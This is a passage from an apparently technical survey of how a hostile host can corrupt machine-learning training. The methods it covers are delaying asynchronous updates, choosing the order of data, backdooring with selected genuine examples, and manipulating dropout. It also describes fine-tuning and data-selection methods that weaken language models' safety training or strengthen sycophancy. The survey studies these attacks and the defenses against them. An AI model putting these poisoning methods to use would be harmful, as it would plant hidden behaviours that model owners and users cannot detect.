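x(τ+1) = ((1 − α)^τ − α)x0

Let α be 0.1 and τ be 100. The honest steps reduce the error to about 0.00003 of its starting value, and the late gradient raises it to about 0.1 of that value. Honest training reaches that level after 22 steps, so the other 79 updates were wasted. A longer pause wastes more updates, since 1,000 honest steps followed by one late gradient also leave an error of 0.1. The scheduler can then repeat this from the new weight.

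Once τ is large enough that (1 − α)^τ is at most α/2, the error after the late gradient is at least α/2 of its starting value. Honest training needs log(α/2)/log(1 − α) steps to get there, so the attack slows training by a factor of at least

τ × log(1 − α)/log(α/2)

For α = 0.1, the slowdown factor is about 0.035τ, or 3.5 for a delay of 100 and 35 for a delay of 1,000. Alistarh and colleagues conclude that with a fixed learning rate, the scheduler can cause a slowdown linear in τmax. Their formal theorem omits the constant and gives the factor as τmax.

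A lower learning rate weakens the attack. At α = 0.01, the late gradient restores only 0.01 of the original error, and the scheduler has to hold it back for 528 steps instead of 29 to meet the condition on τ. But training without an attack then takes about ten times as many steps.

### An upper limit on the slowdown

With a suitably reduced learning rate, the slowdown grows only as √(τmax·n). The proof makes several assumptions:

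- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards in every direction at least as sharply as some parabola, so it has a single minimum. A constant c measures this curvature.
- Gradients change gradually as the weights change, at a rate of at most L.
- The average squared size of a gradient is at most G². Far from the minimum of a strongly convex loss this fails, because gradients grow without limit, so the assumptions fit together only if the weights stay within a bounded region.
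- Additions are atomic, which means that the processor adds a thread's step to whatever value is in memory, in one indivisible operation. If thread 2 in the example had instead written back its own result, 0.9x0, it would have erased nearly all of thread 1's work.

Let d be the number of weights, and count training as successful once the squared distance to the minimum is at most ε. The largest learning rate that the theorem allows is

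α = cε / (G² + 4LG√(ε·d·τmax·n))

At that rate, the probability that T updates never reach the target region is at most

(G² + 4LG√(ε·d·τmax·n)) / (c²εT)

times a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting distance. Without the square-root term, this is the bound for sequential SGD. Most earlier analyses had a term proportional to τmax in its place. With 16 threads and a maximum delay of 1,000,000, √(τmax·n) is only 4,000.

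The improvement comes from the fact that a thread produces no other late gradients while it is paused. A scheduler can therefore arrange a few very long delays or many moderate ones, but not many very long ones. Even if it holds one thread back for almost the whole run, so that τmax is about T, the bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, whereas a bound proportional to τmax/T would not shrink. The guarantee is weak for large networks because of the factor √d, which is about 3,000 for ten million weights. The customer must also choose the learning rate for a value of τmax that the host controls.

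The two results are compatible because they apply to different learning rates. The lower bound holds only when the delay is long relative to the learning rate, and Alistarh and colleagues point out that the condition in their upper bound rules this out.

The upper bound also counts training as successful as soon as the weights enter the target region, even if they leave it again. In the two-thread example, they are within 0.00003 of the minimum just before the late gradient moves them out of the region. A second version of the algorithm deals with this by dividing training into epochs, halving the learning rate after each one and rejecting any gradient computed in an earlier epoch. When the weights reach the target in the last epoch, at most n − 1 older gradients are outstanding, and the learning rate is too small for them to do much harm. The rejection rule should also stop the stale-learning-rate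 attack, since it would reject an update left over from an earlier epoch.

One step of the proof averages over the random example used in update t as if that example were independent of everything before it. This is hard to reconcile with a scheduler that sees the examples and can choose which thread writes next based on what the threads drew. Later work treats this kind of dependence explicitly.

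### Arbitrary delays

The longest delay can be a misleading measure. Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays*, imagine one machine that computes a gradient in a microsecond and another that takes a second. The slow machine's gradients are a million updates old, yet 99.9999% of all updates use fresh ones. For convex losses with gradients no larger than G and a starting distance of at most R from the minimum, they prove that the expected excess loss after T updates is at most

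3GR√(n/T)

whatever the delays. The proof compares the real weights with those of an imaginary run in which each gradient takes effect as soon as a worker starts computing it. The two sets of weights never differ by more than the n − 1 gradients still outstanding, however old those are.

Attia, Gaash and Koren (2024), in *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching*, replace the number of workers with a quantile of the delays, such as the median. Their method keeps the weights fixed while it collects a batch of gradients computed at those weights, discarding any computed at earlier weights. It then averages the batch and takes one step. If just over half the gradients arrive immediately and the rest extremely late, the median delay is zero, and the late gradients slow training by only a constant factor. In simulated training on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset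 of small pictures of clothing, a slightly relaxed version of the method reached 87.4% accuracy with 640 workers, compared with 86.2% for plain asynchronous SGD. With 40 workers there was almost no difference.

They also prove a lower bound for plain asynchronous SGD with a fixed learning rate, again using a parabola. Suppose 100 workers all compute gradients at the starting weight x = 1, and the program applies them one after another with α = 0.1. Each moves the weight by −0.1, so it ends at −9, nine times as far from the minimum as it began. The stale-gradient attack relies on the same accumulation. If the program averaged the 100 gradients instead, it would take one step, to 0.9. For the loss βx²/2 and any learning rate above 6/(β(1 + τmax)), the squared gradient averaged over the run is at least

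4β(1 + τmax)(f(x0) − f*)/T

where f* is the lowest possible loss. This holds even if every later gradient is fresh. Smaller learning rates avoid the overshoot, but in the worst case they make training so slow that the bound is of the same order.

The adversary in these theorems is weaker than the 2018 scheduler because it fixes all the delays before training begins, without regard to the data. The theorems therefore don't cover a host that chooses which thread to pause by looking at the thread's minibatch. Dahan, Reshef and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD* that when delays depend on the data, a method that discards or shrinks late gradients gives less weight to examples that take longer to process, and so trains on a different mixture from the one intended. The drift towards short answers in reinforcement learning has a similar cause.

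Their remedy keeps late gradients. The program maintains a running average of past gradients, in which each gradient's weight is normally multiplied by 1 − β at each step. A gradient that arrives τ steps late enters with weight β(1 − β)^τ, the weight it would have had by then if it had arrived on time. A more elaborate version gives the first convergence guarantee for smooth convex losses with data-dependent delays. In this guarantee, the number of workers, n, affects only a term that shrinks as 1/T, not the main term, which shrinks as 1/√T. In the best earlier bound for such delays, the main term grew as √n, so 100 workers made it ten times larger than one worker did.

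This guarantee comes closest to covering a real host, but it still requires each example to be drawn fairly, regardless of which weights the worker uses it with. The biased-minibatch attack violates that condition because the host decides which weights a lopsided minibatch is used with. A program that read the weights before drawing the minibatch would remove this particular vulnerability.

### Workers with different data

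The results so far assume that every worker draws from the same data. If each worker holds its own share, as when several hospitals train a model together, a host can do more harm by stalling one worker. Mishchenko and colleagues show that in this setting standard asynchronous SGD is left with an error that more training does not reduce, and its size depends on how much the workers' data differ.

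Other methods can avoid that error, but they must wait for the slow workers. Tyurin (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Asynchronous Optimization Is Surprisingly Difficult*, compares the best possible training times with shared and separate data. The time depends on the harmonic mean of the workers' computing times when they share data, which one very slow worker barely affects, and on the ordinary mean when each has its own. If nine workers take one second per gradient and the host slows the tenth to 1,000 seconds, the harmonic mean is 1.1 seconds and the ordinary mean is about 101. Tyurin proves that for high accuracy no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the ordinary mean merely because the workers' data are similar, however similar they are.

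Where the data are shared, giving up asynchrony may slow training only a little. According to *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* (2026), synchronous methods with a well-chosen number of workers take at most 2 log(n + 1) times the best possible time, or about 14 times for 1,000 workers. This worst-case slowdown is modest given that synchrony removes the races that the scheduling attacks exploit.

### What the theorems leave open

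An adversary who strikes just before training stops cares about the final weights, but many of the guarantees cover something else.

| Result for convex losses | What the delays may depend on | Weights the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alistarh and colleagues, basic algorithm | The threads' random choices | Some version reached during the run |
| Alistarh and colleagues, with epochs | The threads' random choices | The final version |
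| Mishchenko and colleagues, fixed learning rate | The data | The average of all versions |
| Attia and colleagues | Nothing, as they are fixed in advance | Usually an average or a randomly chosen version |
| Dahan and colleagues | The data | A weighted average of all versions |

A single bad update at the end changes a plain average over T versions of the model by only 1/T of the update's size. Averaging could therefore weaken a last-minute attack on a convex problem, but the program that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked returns the last version.

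The gap is wider for neural networks. A strongly convex loss has one minimum, so every run that converges ends near the same weights. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the theorems for non-convex losses guarantee only that the gradient becomes small at a randomly chosen point in the run. A model biased towards one label can meet that condition just as well as an unbiased one.

Delay also affects which minima a network can reach. Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, study training near a minimum whose curvature in the steepest direction is a. With a constant delay of τ updates, the weights settle there only if

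αa < 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2))

Without delay the limit is 2, and with a delay of 32 it is 0.048. At the same learning rate, training with that delay can settle only in minima about 41 times flatter. To test this, Giladi and colleagues trained VGG-11, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 epochs without delay and then added a delay. The network left the minimum it had reached when the learning rate was above a threshold, which was inversely proportional to the delay, as predicted.

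In shorter runs with a delay of 32 and no other adjustment, the same network scored 10%, no better than guessing. With a lower learning rate and 30% more epochs, it scored 84.7%, about the same as a comparable synchronous run. A host that delayed every update could therefore prevent training from reaching some minima unless the customer lowered the learning rate. But Giladi and colleagues consider only constant and random delays, and they classify minima by sharpness, not by which labels the resulting models favour. The evidence for bias towards a chosen label is still experimental.

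## Corrupting a model by choosing the order of its data

An adversary who controls the host can corrupt even synchronous training, because the program relies on the host to deliver its examples and their order affects the model. The scheduling attacks don't work there, since pausing a worker only delays the next step. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) reduced image classifiers' accuracy to that of random guessing by serving genuine, correctly labelled examples in an order chosen to disrupt training. By repeating some examples and leaving out others, they also planted backdoors, which none of the scheduling attacks could do.

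### Why the result of an epoch depends on order

Two training steps are enough to show that the order of the data changes the resulting weight. Suppose one minibatch has the loss x²/2 and another has the loss 2(x − 1)², so their gradients are x and 4(x − 1). The weight x starts at 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the program uses the x²/2 minibatch first, x moves to 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8 and then to 1.8 − 0.1 × 3.2 = 1.48. In the opposite order, x moves to 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 and then to 1.6 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.44.

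The results differ because the program computes the second gradient at weights that the first step has already changed. Let gⱼ be the gradient of minibatch j at the starting weights, and let Hⱼ be the curvature of its loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change. The first step moves the weights by −αg₁, so the second gradient is about g₂ − αH₂g₁. Repeating this for N minibatches gives

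θ(N+1) = θ(1) − α Σ gⱼ + α² Σ Hⱼgₖ + terms of order α³N³

where the second sum covers every pair in which minibatch k comes before minibatch j. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second is not. In the example, the gradients at x = 2 are 2 and 4, and the curvatures are 1 and 4. The order-dependent term is 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 0.08 if x²/2 comes first and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = 0.04 if it comes second. The formula therefore predicts the difference of 0.04 exactly.

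An epoch of 391 steps contains about 76,000 such pairs, so small effects can add up. But at a learning rate of 0.1, αN is about 39, and the neglected terms are no longer small. The formula shows where order enters the calculation, but it can't predict how much damage an order chosen by an adversary will do in a real epoch.

Shumailov and colleagues also worked out when sorting is certain to enlarge the order-dependent term. For a single weight and normally distributed gradients, serving the largest gradients first raises the term's expected value if

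σ/μ ≥ √π(M/m − 1)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the minibatch gradients, and M and m are the largest and smallest curvature. If the curvature varies by a factor of 1.5, σ must be at least 0.89μ. Random minibatches tend to fail this test because averaging 32 random examples makes σ about 5.7 times smaller than it is for single examples. An attacker who fills each minibatch with similar examples prevents this averaging. This suggests that moving examples between minibatches should do more harm than changing the order of the minibatches, and the experiments agree.

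### Reordering, reshuffling and replacement

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack. The table applies each to six examples, a to f, in minibatches of two.

| Delivery | Minibatches | Does each example appear once per epoch? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | ab, cd, ef | Yes |
| Reordering | ef, ab, cd | Yes |
| Reshuffling | af, bd, ce | Yes |
| Replacement | ab, ab, ef | No |

Reordering and reshuffling both require the attacker to rank the data. Ranking by gradient would work best but takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues rank by loss instead. An example that the network gets badly wrong usually has a large gradient. An attacker without access to the model can estimate the losses by training a surrogate, a second and usually smaller model, on the same data.

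During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on unchanged, keeps a copy and trains the surrogate. At the start of each later epoch, it ranks the stored examples or minibatches by the surrogate's loss. When the training program requests data, the attacker replaces the original minibatch with one of its own, while continuing to train the surrogate. It can serve the data from low loss to high, from high to low, alternately from the two ends of the ranking inwards, or from the middle outwards.

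The surrogate can be much weaker than the real model. Shumailov and colleagues used LeNet-5 as the surrogate to attack ResNet-18, and reshuffling worked about as well as it did when they ranked the examples by ResNet-18's own losses.

### How much accuracy the model loses

They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 labels) and AGNews (news items to sort by topic). The table gives test accuracy with minibatches of 32, and each range covers the four orders. The attacker reused the data it had captured in the first epoch in the "fixed" rows and sampled the data afresh every epoch in the "redrawn" rows.

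| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reshuffling, fixed | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffling, redrawn | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |
| Reordering, fixed | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reordering, redrawn | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |

The figures of 26% to 31% for reshuffling on CIFAR-10 understate the damage. Shumailov and colleagues report each run at the epoch with the lowest test loss, and for the reshuffled models this was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only collecting data. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. A customer who took the final model would immediately notice that it was useless.

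Reordering looks like the stealthier attack, but most of its effect seems to come from repeating identical minibatches rather than from their order. In the fixed version, the network saw the same minibatches in every epoch, with the same random crops and rotations of each image, which developers normally vary to stop a network from memorising its training images. Under this version, ResNet-18 classified more than 99% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, compared with 95.5% in honest training, while its test accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points. When the attacker redrew the data, reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about one point. Reordering had almost no effect on AGNews in either version, perhaps because the text had no random variations to lose.

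The results come from single runs. Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation of test accuracy at 1% to 3% for images and up to 15% for text, so the reshuffling results for text are only rough estimates. They trained ResNet-18 with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times Adam's default. They note that the attacks need a high enough learning rate, which is consistent with the α² in the order-dependent term.

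A hostile order can also do lasting damage in a single epoch. In another experiment, the attacker interfered only in epoch 10 of 100. The worst order filled each minibatch with images of one label, which undid the earlier training and lowered performance for more than 90 epochs. The cross-entropy gradient helps explain why. If a network gives every image in such a minibatch a probability of 0.9 for its correct label, the average gradient for that label's score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Its magnitude is more than four times that of the gradient from the lopsided minibatch in the scheduling example, and the next minibatch pushes the network just as hard towards a different label.

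Simple models are vulnerable too, though less so. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to points scattered around y = 2x + 17, sorting the points by error and using one per step. The two parameters circled the best values without reaching them, and a higher learning rate widened the circles. With four points per step, the parameters converged. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses reshuffling attacks on a class of problems in which one set of parameters is adjusted to lower an objective and another to raise it. Under its assumptions, training still converges under attack, with an error that eventually shrinks roughly as 1/K² after K epochs. As with delayed updates, training provably converges on well-behaved problems, but neural networks fail in some experiments.

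### Imitating a poisoned minibatch with genuine examples

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and giving them the label the attacker wants. Shumailov and colleagues found a way to plant one without training on altered images. A training step depends only on the average gradient of the minibatch, so a set of genuine images with nearly the same average gradient as a set of poisoned ones changes the model in nearly the same way.

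Suppose a model has one weight and the poisoned minibatch would give a gradient of 3. If genuine images have gradients of −1, 2, 4 and 9, the attacker can deliver the two with gradients of 2 and 4, which average 3. A real network has millions of weights, and one set of images has to come close on all of them at once. The attacker therefore looks for the genuine images X that minimise

‖∇loss(θ, poisoned images) − ∇loss(θ, X)‖²

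Trying every possible minibatch is impossible, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 at random and kept the closest match. They found that filling up to 30% of the minibatch with ordinary examples gave the best balance between planting the backdoor and preserving normal performance.

They also estimate how many candidates the search needs. For one weight, with a tolerance ε that is small compared with σ, the attacker finds a match with probability 1 − p after about

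n = ln p / ln(1 − 2(ε/σ)φ(z))

candidates. Here z is the distance from the mean gradient to the target, in standard deviations, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that distance. For a target two standard deviations away, a tolerance of 0.1σ and a 95% chance of success, n is 276. With minibatches four times as large, σ halves, so the same target is four standard deviations away and n rises to about 56,000. Larger minibatches should therefore make the attack harder. Some targets are out of reach however long the search. For example, if the gradient for one weight is always exactly twice the gradient for another, no selection of genuine examples can make the two equal.

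The main experiment attacked VGG-16, a deeper version of VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. Shumailov and colleagues describe using up to 20 chosen minibatches in each of ten epochs, followed by 80 more. The caption to their results instead describes ten normal epochs followed by ten chosen minibatches. Most models learned the trigger after three to five chosen minibatches. The table shows how often models gave the attacker's label to images with a flag-like trigger pattern, along with the standard deviation across target labels.

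| Training | Minibatches of 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9% ± 1.5 | 9.8% ± 1.3 | 10.0% ± 2.3 |
| Altered images | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 99.6% ± 0.2 | 99.7% ± 0.4 |
| Genuine images, access to the model | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 77.1% ± 17.0 | 69.5% ± 20.7 |
| Genuine images, surrogate only | 56.3% ± 19.6 | 48.8% ± 23.3 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |

In their summary, Shumailov and colleagues compare a 91% success rate with access to the model to 68% with only a surrogate. Each figure is the best result for its setting, and the two come from different minibatch sizes. With minibatches of 32, the surrogate attack succeeded only 56% of the time. With access to the model, success falls as minibatches grow, as the estimate predicts. The surrogate results show no such trend, and they vary too widely to support much more than the conclusion that the attack often works.

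Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about two points of honest training, so a normal test would not reveal the backdoor. However, the trigger pattern was conspicuous because it affected 30% of the image. A different trigger of the same strength, nine white lines, produced the attacker's label only 22% to 34% of the time when the attacker had access to the model, and 16% to 18% without it.

The same method can change the label a model gives to one chosen image. Three to five chosen minibatches were enough for ResNet-18, but VGG-16 needed about 50. In a small text classifier, a trigger of 50 commas produced the attacker's label 69% of the time with minibatches of 32, compared with 16% without an attack. With minibatches of 128, the rate was only 5%.

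### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated all the experiments, but later work has tested parts of the idea. The most striking results concern fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on US survey data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They measured unfairness as the gap between men and women in true and false positive rates.

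That gap varied greatly between honest runs, mainly because of data order. Across 50 runs with different starting weights but the same shuffles, the gap rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when the runs had the same starting weights but different shuffles. The most recent minibatches had the most influence. When Ganesh and colleagues gave 1,000 partly trained models with different histories the same final sequence of minibatches, the models ended with similar gaps.

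An attacker who controls the order of the data can make a model less fair with one extra epoch of training. Ganesh and colleagues arranged the data so that the later minibatches contained one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women. They moved the surplus examples to the start of the epoch, so the model still saw every example exactly once. The gap between men and women widened while overall performance changed little, even when training included either of two standard methods for reducing bias, although one limited the damage. High-earning women were rare in the data, and the network's predictions for them were less certain and therefore easy to shift.

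This attack needs only the sex and income label of each example, not a surrogate model. It is harder to notice than the reshuffling attacks because it leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. Like the scheduling attacks, it works by controlling the last updates before training stops.

Controlling the first updates seems to achieve less. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) moved up to 100 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set to the start of training. They used a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative and stops learning if its input is negative for every example. The attacker, who had full access to the model, therefore picked each image to push the sum of one layer's weights as low as possible. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% without the attack. Each result comes from one run, and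 moving 20 images lowered accuracy by 0.54 points while moving 50 lowered it by only 0.26, so chance could account for much of the drop in accuracy.

### Language models

Order also affects language models, but most of the evidence comes from attempts to improve training. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes models trained on texts sorted by difficulty. Training again on a shuffled version of the texts used up to the best point of a run gave better results than random sampling from the full dataset, but the original order did better still. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares a random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty in Pythia, a family of open language models. Order affected measures of training stability, but the differences narrowed in larger models. None of these experiments tested hostile orders, but if the same holds for them, larger models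 would be harder to damage this way.

An attacker would also need a practical way to search for a harmful order. In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate the weights that any given order would produce, using saved checkpoints and an expansion much like the one above, adapted to Adam. They developed the method to design better training sequences, but it could also help an attacker compare harmful ones without retraining the model each time.

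The closest test of a hostile data order concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), the attacker fine-tunes a model on 100 selected, harmless-looking samples and then on a normal task dataset. The first stage weakens the model's safety training, and the damage largely remains after the second. The damage fades faster at higher learning rates when the second dataset differs from the first. Because the attacker also selects the samples and trains on them separately, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

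In other work on language models, as in replacement, the attacker chooses which genuine examples the model sees. One method in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) looks for harmless examples whose gradients would make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, much as Shumailov and colleagues match a poisoned gradient. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a technique by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects from existing preference data, which are pairs of answers marked as better or worse. Training on the selected pairs strengthens a trait such as sycophancy, even in models that were not used to select them. The technique would therefore help an adversary who can read the data but not the model.

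Nobody appears to have measured what an attacker could do to the pretraining of a large language model by choosing the order of its data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studies models trained on maliciously inserted documents, but it explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot control their order.

### What the host must see, and how to stop it

Shumailov and colleagues list several places where an attacker could intervene: the operating system's handling of file requests, the disk, the distributed storage manager, the sampling software, and the code that fetches data in advance. Their weaker attacker has no prior knowledge of the data but reads every example and label as they pass through. An enclave that receives encrypted data and decrypts them internally prevents the attacker from reading them.

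A host can still control the order of encrypted data. It could deliver the same minibatches in every epoch without knowing what they contain. The fixed reordering attack did this, but it also repeated the same crops and rotations, which an enclave could prevent by varying the images itself. The experiments do not show how much harm the repeated minibatches would do on their own.

Internal shuffling closes this gap. The enclave draws a new random order for every epoch, requests each example by number and checks that it has received the right one. Without this check, the host could return a different genuine example that is also correctly encrypted. A commenter in *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a blog discussion, compares the remedy to quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is normally fast but very slow on certain inputs. If the algorithm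 makes its own random choices, an adversary can't easily prepare such an input.

The next table follows from what each attack requires. Shumailov and colleagues did not test their attacks against an enclave.

| Attack | What the host must know | Encryption only | Encryption and internal shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same minibatches | Nothing about their contents | Possible | Blocked |
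| Sorting by label or by group | The label or group of each example | Possible if file names, sizes or positions reveal it | Blocked |
| Sorting by loss | The examples and their labels | Possible if the host can match the files to a public dataset | Blocked |
| Backdoor by replacement | The examples, their labels, and the model or a surrogate | Possible only with a recognisable public dataset, and then with a surrogate | Blocked |
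| Withholding examples | Nothing, unless it wants to bias the model | Possible | Stops training, or removes the examples if the program skips failed reads |

Some programs group the examples into minibatches first and then shuffle only the minibatches. If a hostile host supplies the examples in its own order, this shuffle prevents it from choosing the order of the minibatches, but it can still choose which examples each one contains. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), a paper on privacy in training, reports a search of public code that found about 290 files that shuffled only the minibatches and about 10,800 that shuffled the examples first.

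When a dataset is too large for memory, a program may read the examples in sequence and shuffle only those in a temporary buffer. If the host sorts a million examples and the buffer holds 10,000, most minibatches will come from a narrow part of the sorted order. The enclave can avoid this by choosing example indices from the whole dataset before it requests any examples.

The host can watch these requests and learn the order, but in synchronous training it cannot use that knowledge to change the order. Internal shuffling therefore doesn't need the high-overhead techniques for hiding memory accesses that a defense against the biased-minibatch attack needs. Internal shuffling doesn't stop that attack, in which the host pauses threads to select among honestly drawn minibatches. It also depends on a seed that the host can neither choose nor predict, so Shumailov and colleagues urge developers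 to show where the randomness behind their minibatches comes from.

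## Corrupting a model by choosing its random numbers

A training program uses pseudorandom numbers to shuffle the data, set the network's starting weights, distort images and choose which units to switch off (dropout). An adversary who controls those numbers, or the code that uses them, can corrupt the model even without tampering with the shuffling. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) trained networks that almost never recognised one kind of image, just by changing which units the program switched off.

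### How one seed determines every draw

A pseudorandom generator keeps an internal number, its state, and computes each new state from the last one by a fixed rule. Most popular generators build on the rule

X(n+1) = (aX(n) + c) mod m

where X(0) is the seed, a, c and m are constants, and "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Let a be 5, c be 3 and m be 16. From a seed of 7, the first new state is the remainder of 38 divided by 16, which is 6, and the next five are 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. If the program switches off a unit whenever its number is below 8, it switches off the first, second and sixth of six units. A seed of 8 gives 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and 14, so the program switches off only the third.

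Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can compute the whole sequence in advance. This is also true of PCG64, the default generator in NumPy. PCG64 applies the same rule to a 128-bit state and scrambles the bits before output (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, 2023).

The seed therefore has to come from a safe source, but often it does not. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines 13 machine-learning libraries. Keras uses the fixed string "global_seed" unless the user changes it. On Linux, PyTorch takes its seed from /dev/urandom, the operating system's source of random numbers, whose output a hostile operating system can choose. Inside an SGX enclave, PyTorch uses the enclave's own runtime library instead.

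Prabhu and colleagues also list the points at which training draws random numbers and what an attacker could gain at each.

| Random choice | Purpose | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data into training and test sets | Makes both sets representative | Keeps some examples or labels out of training |
| Drawing minibatches | Gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient | Lower accuracy, slower training, backdoors, unfairness |
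| Augmentation (random crops, rotations and colour changes) | Makes the training images more varied | A backdoor |
| Initial weights | Lets different units learn different things | Lower accuracy or slower training |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | Prevents overfitting | Errors on chosen labels |
| Fractional max-pooling (shrinking an image by random regions inside the network) | Prevents overfitting | Worse results on new images, though nobody has published an attack |
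| Privacy noise | Hides each person's contribution to the model | Recovery of private training data |

Privacy noise differs from the other random numbers because an attacker who targets it mainly gains information. Differentially private training adds random noise to the gradients so that the model reveals little about any single example. An attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it. One method in TensorFlow Federated, a library for training on many participants' data, seeds its noise from the server's clock. If a participant can guess the starting time to within ten seconds, it has only 10 million seeds to try, one for each microsecond. Noise also lowers accuracy, which gives the trainer a motive to cheat. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) lists reused noise and predictable randomness among the ways a company might quietly improve its model by weakening privacy.

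### Choosing which units to drop

During training, a dropout layer sets each unit's output to zero with probability r, often 0.5, and multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − r) to keep the average the same. This stops units from relying too heavily on one another. After training, the program turns dropout off and uses the whole network.

An auditor can check that the layer drops about the right number of units and rescales the others correctly, but the attacker in Yuan and colleagues' work passes both checks. Suppose four units output 1, 2, 5 and 9, and r is 0.5. An honest layer might return 2, 0, 0 and 18, while the attacker returns 2, 4, 0 and 0. Both results have two zeros and two doubled values, but the attacker has dropped the two largest outputs.

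Choosing a model's random numbers does little harm unless the attacker chooses them well. In a naive version of the attack, the attacker always dropped the first half of the images in each minibatch. After 12 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 82.8% in honest training. The network still learned from the other half, and honest shuffling kept changing which images that half contained.

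The min activation attack drops the units with the largest outputs, as in the example. Those units carry most of the information that distinguishes one label from another, and the weights attached to them receive no update while the units are off. The attacker does not need to know the labels, but the attack depends on a high dropout rate, and the networks recovered when Yuan and colleagues lowered the rate.

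The sample dropping attack drops every unit for images of a target label, so the network almost never learns from them. The attacker then drops units for the other images at random to reach the expected total. If target images make up 10% of a minibatch and r is 0.5, the attacker drops the other images' units at a rate of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 44%.

In the neuron separation attack, the attacker isolates a tenth of the units in the layer by dropping them for every image except a handful with the target label, so these units learn only to favour that label. When the program turns dropout off after training, these units slightly bias every prediction towards the target label. On CIFAR-10, the isolated units needed to be active for only about six target images in the whole run.

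The table shows the results for one target label. Recall is the share of images with that label that the model identifies correctly. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right.

| Measure | Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Honest | 97.4% | 82.8% | 60.9% |
| | Min activation | 12.1% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| | Sample dropping | 88.0% | 74.4% | 59.7% |
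| | Neuron separation | 97.2% | 81.3% | 61.2% |
| Recall of target | Honest | 98.9% | 84.5% | 80.2% |
| | Sample dropping | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Neuron separation | 99.5% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Precision for target | Honest | 97.9% | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| | Neuron separation | 95.6% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

Precision for the target label on CIFAR-100 can fall from 81.7% to 47.1% while overall accuracy stays unchanged because the target is only one of 100 labels. The test set has 100 images of it. The attacked model finds 98 of them and wrongly gives the label to about 110 other images, compared with about 18 for a model trained without the attack. The extra errors affect fewer than 1% of the 10,000 test images, so a customer would need to check each label, not just overall accuracy, to notice them.

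The neuron separation figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because each is the best of five attacked runs, while the figures for honest runs are averages of five. Yuan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an attacker can also train several times and keep the best result.

Unlike the scheduling attacks, this one can work early in training, because the attacker keeps the biased units switched off for the rest of the run and later training does not correct them. When the isolated units were trained on ten target images in a single epoch, precision fell by about 20 points if that epoch came in the first half of training, and by less if it came later.

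A blind version of the attack does not need labels. The attacker groups similar inputs to the dropout layer and exposes the isolated units to ten inputs from one group. This biased the model towards the group's most common label in 11 of 12 runs, but the attacker could not choose the label, and accuracy fell by 1 to 9 points.

In these experiments, Yuan and colleagues replaced PyTorch's dropout layer, not just its random numbers. Their layer could read the units' outputs and, for some attacks, the labels. If the customer trains in an enclave, a modified layer changes the attested hash, and the host cannot read the outputs. An adversary who only supplied random numbers could not carry out the min activation attack, because they would not know which outputs were large. They could in principle carry out sample dropping if they supplied every number and knew where the target images fell in each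 minibatch. Yuan and colleagues leave attacks through the random number generator to future work.

### Initial weights and augmentation

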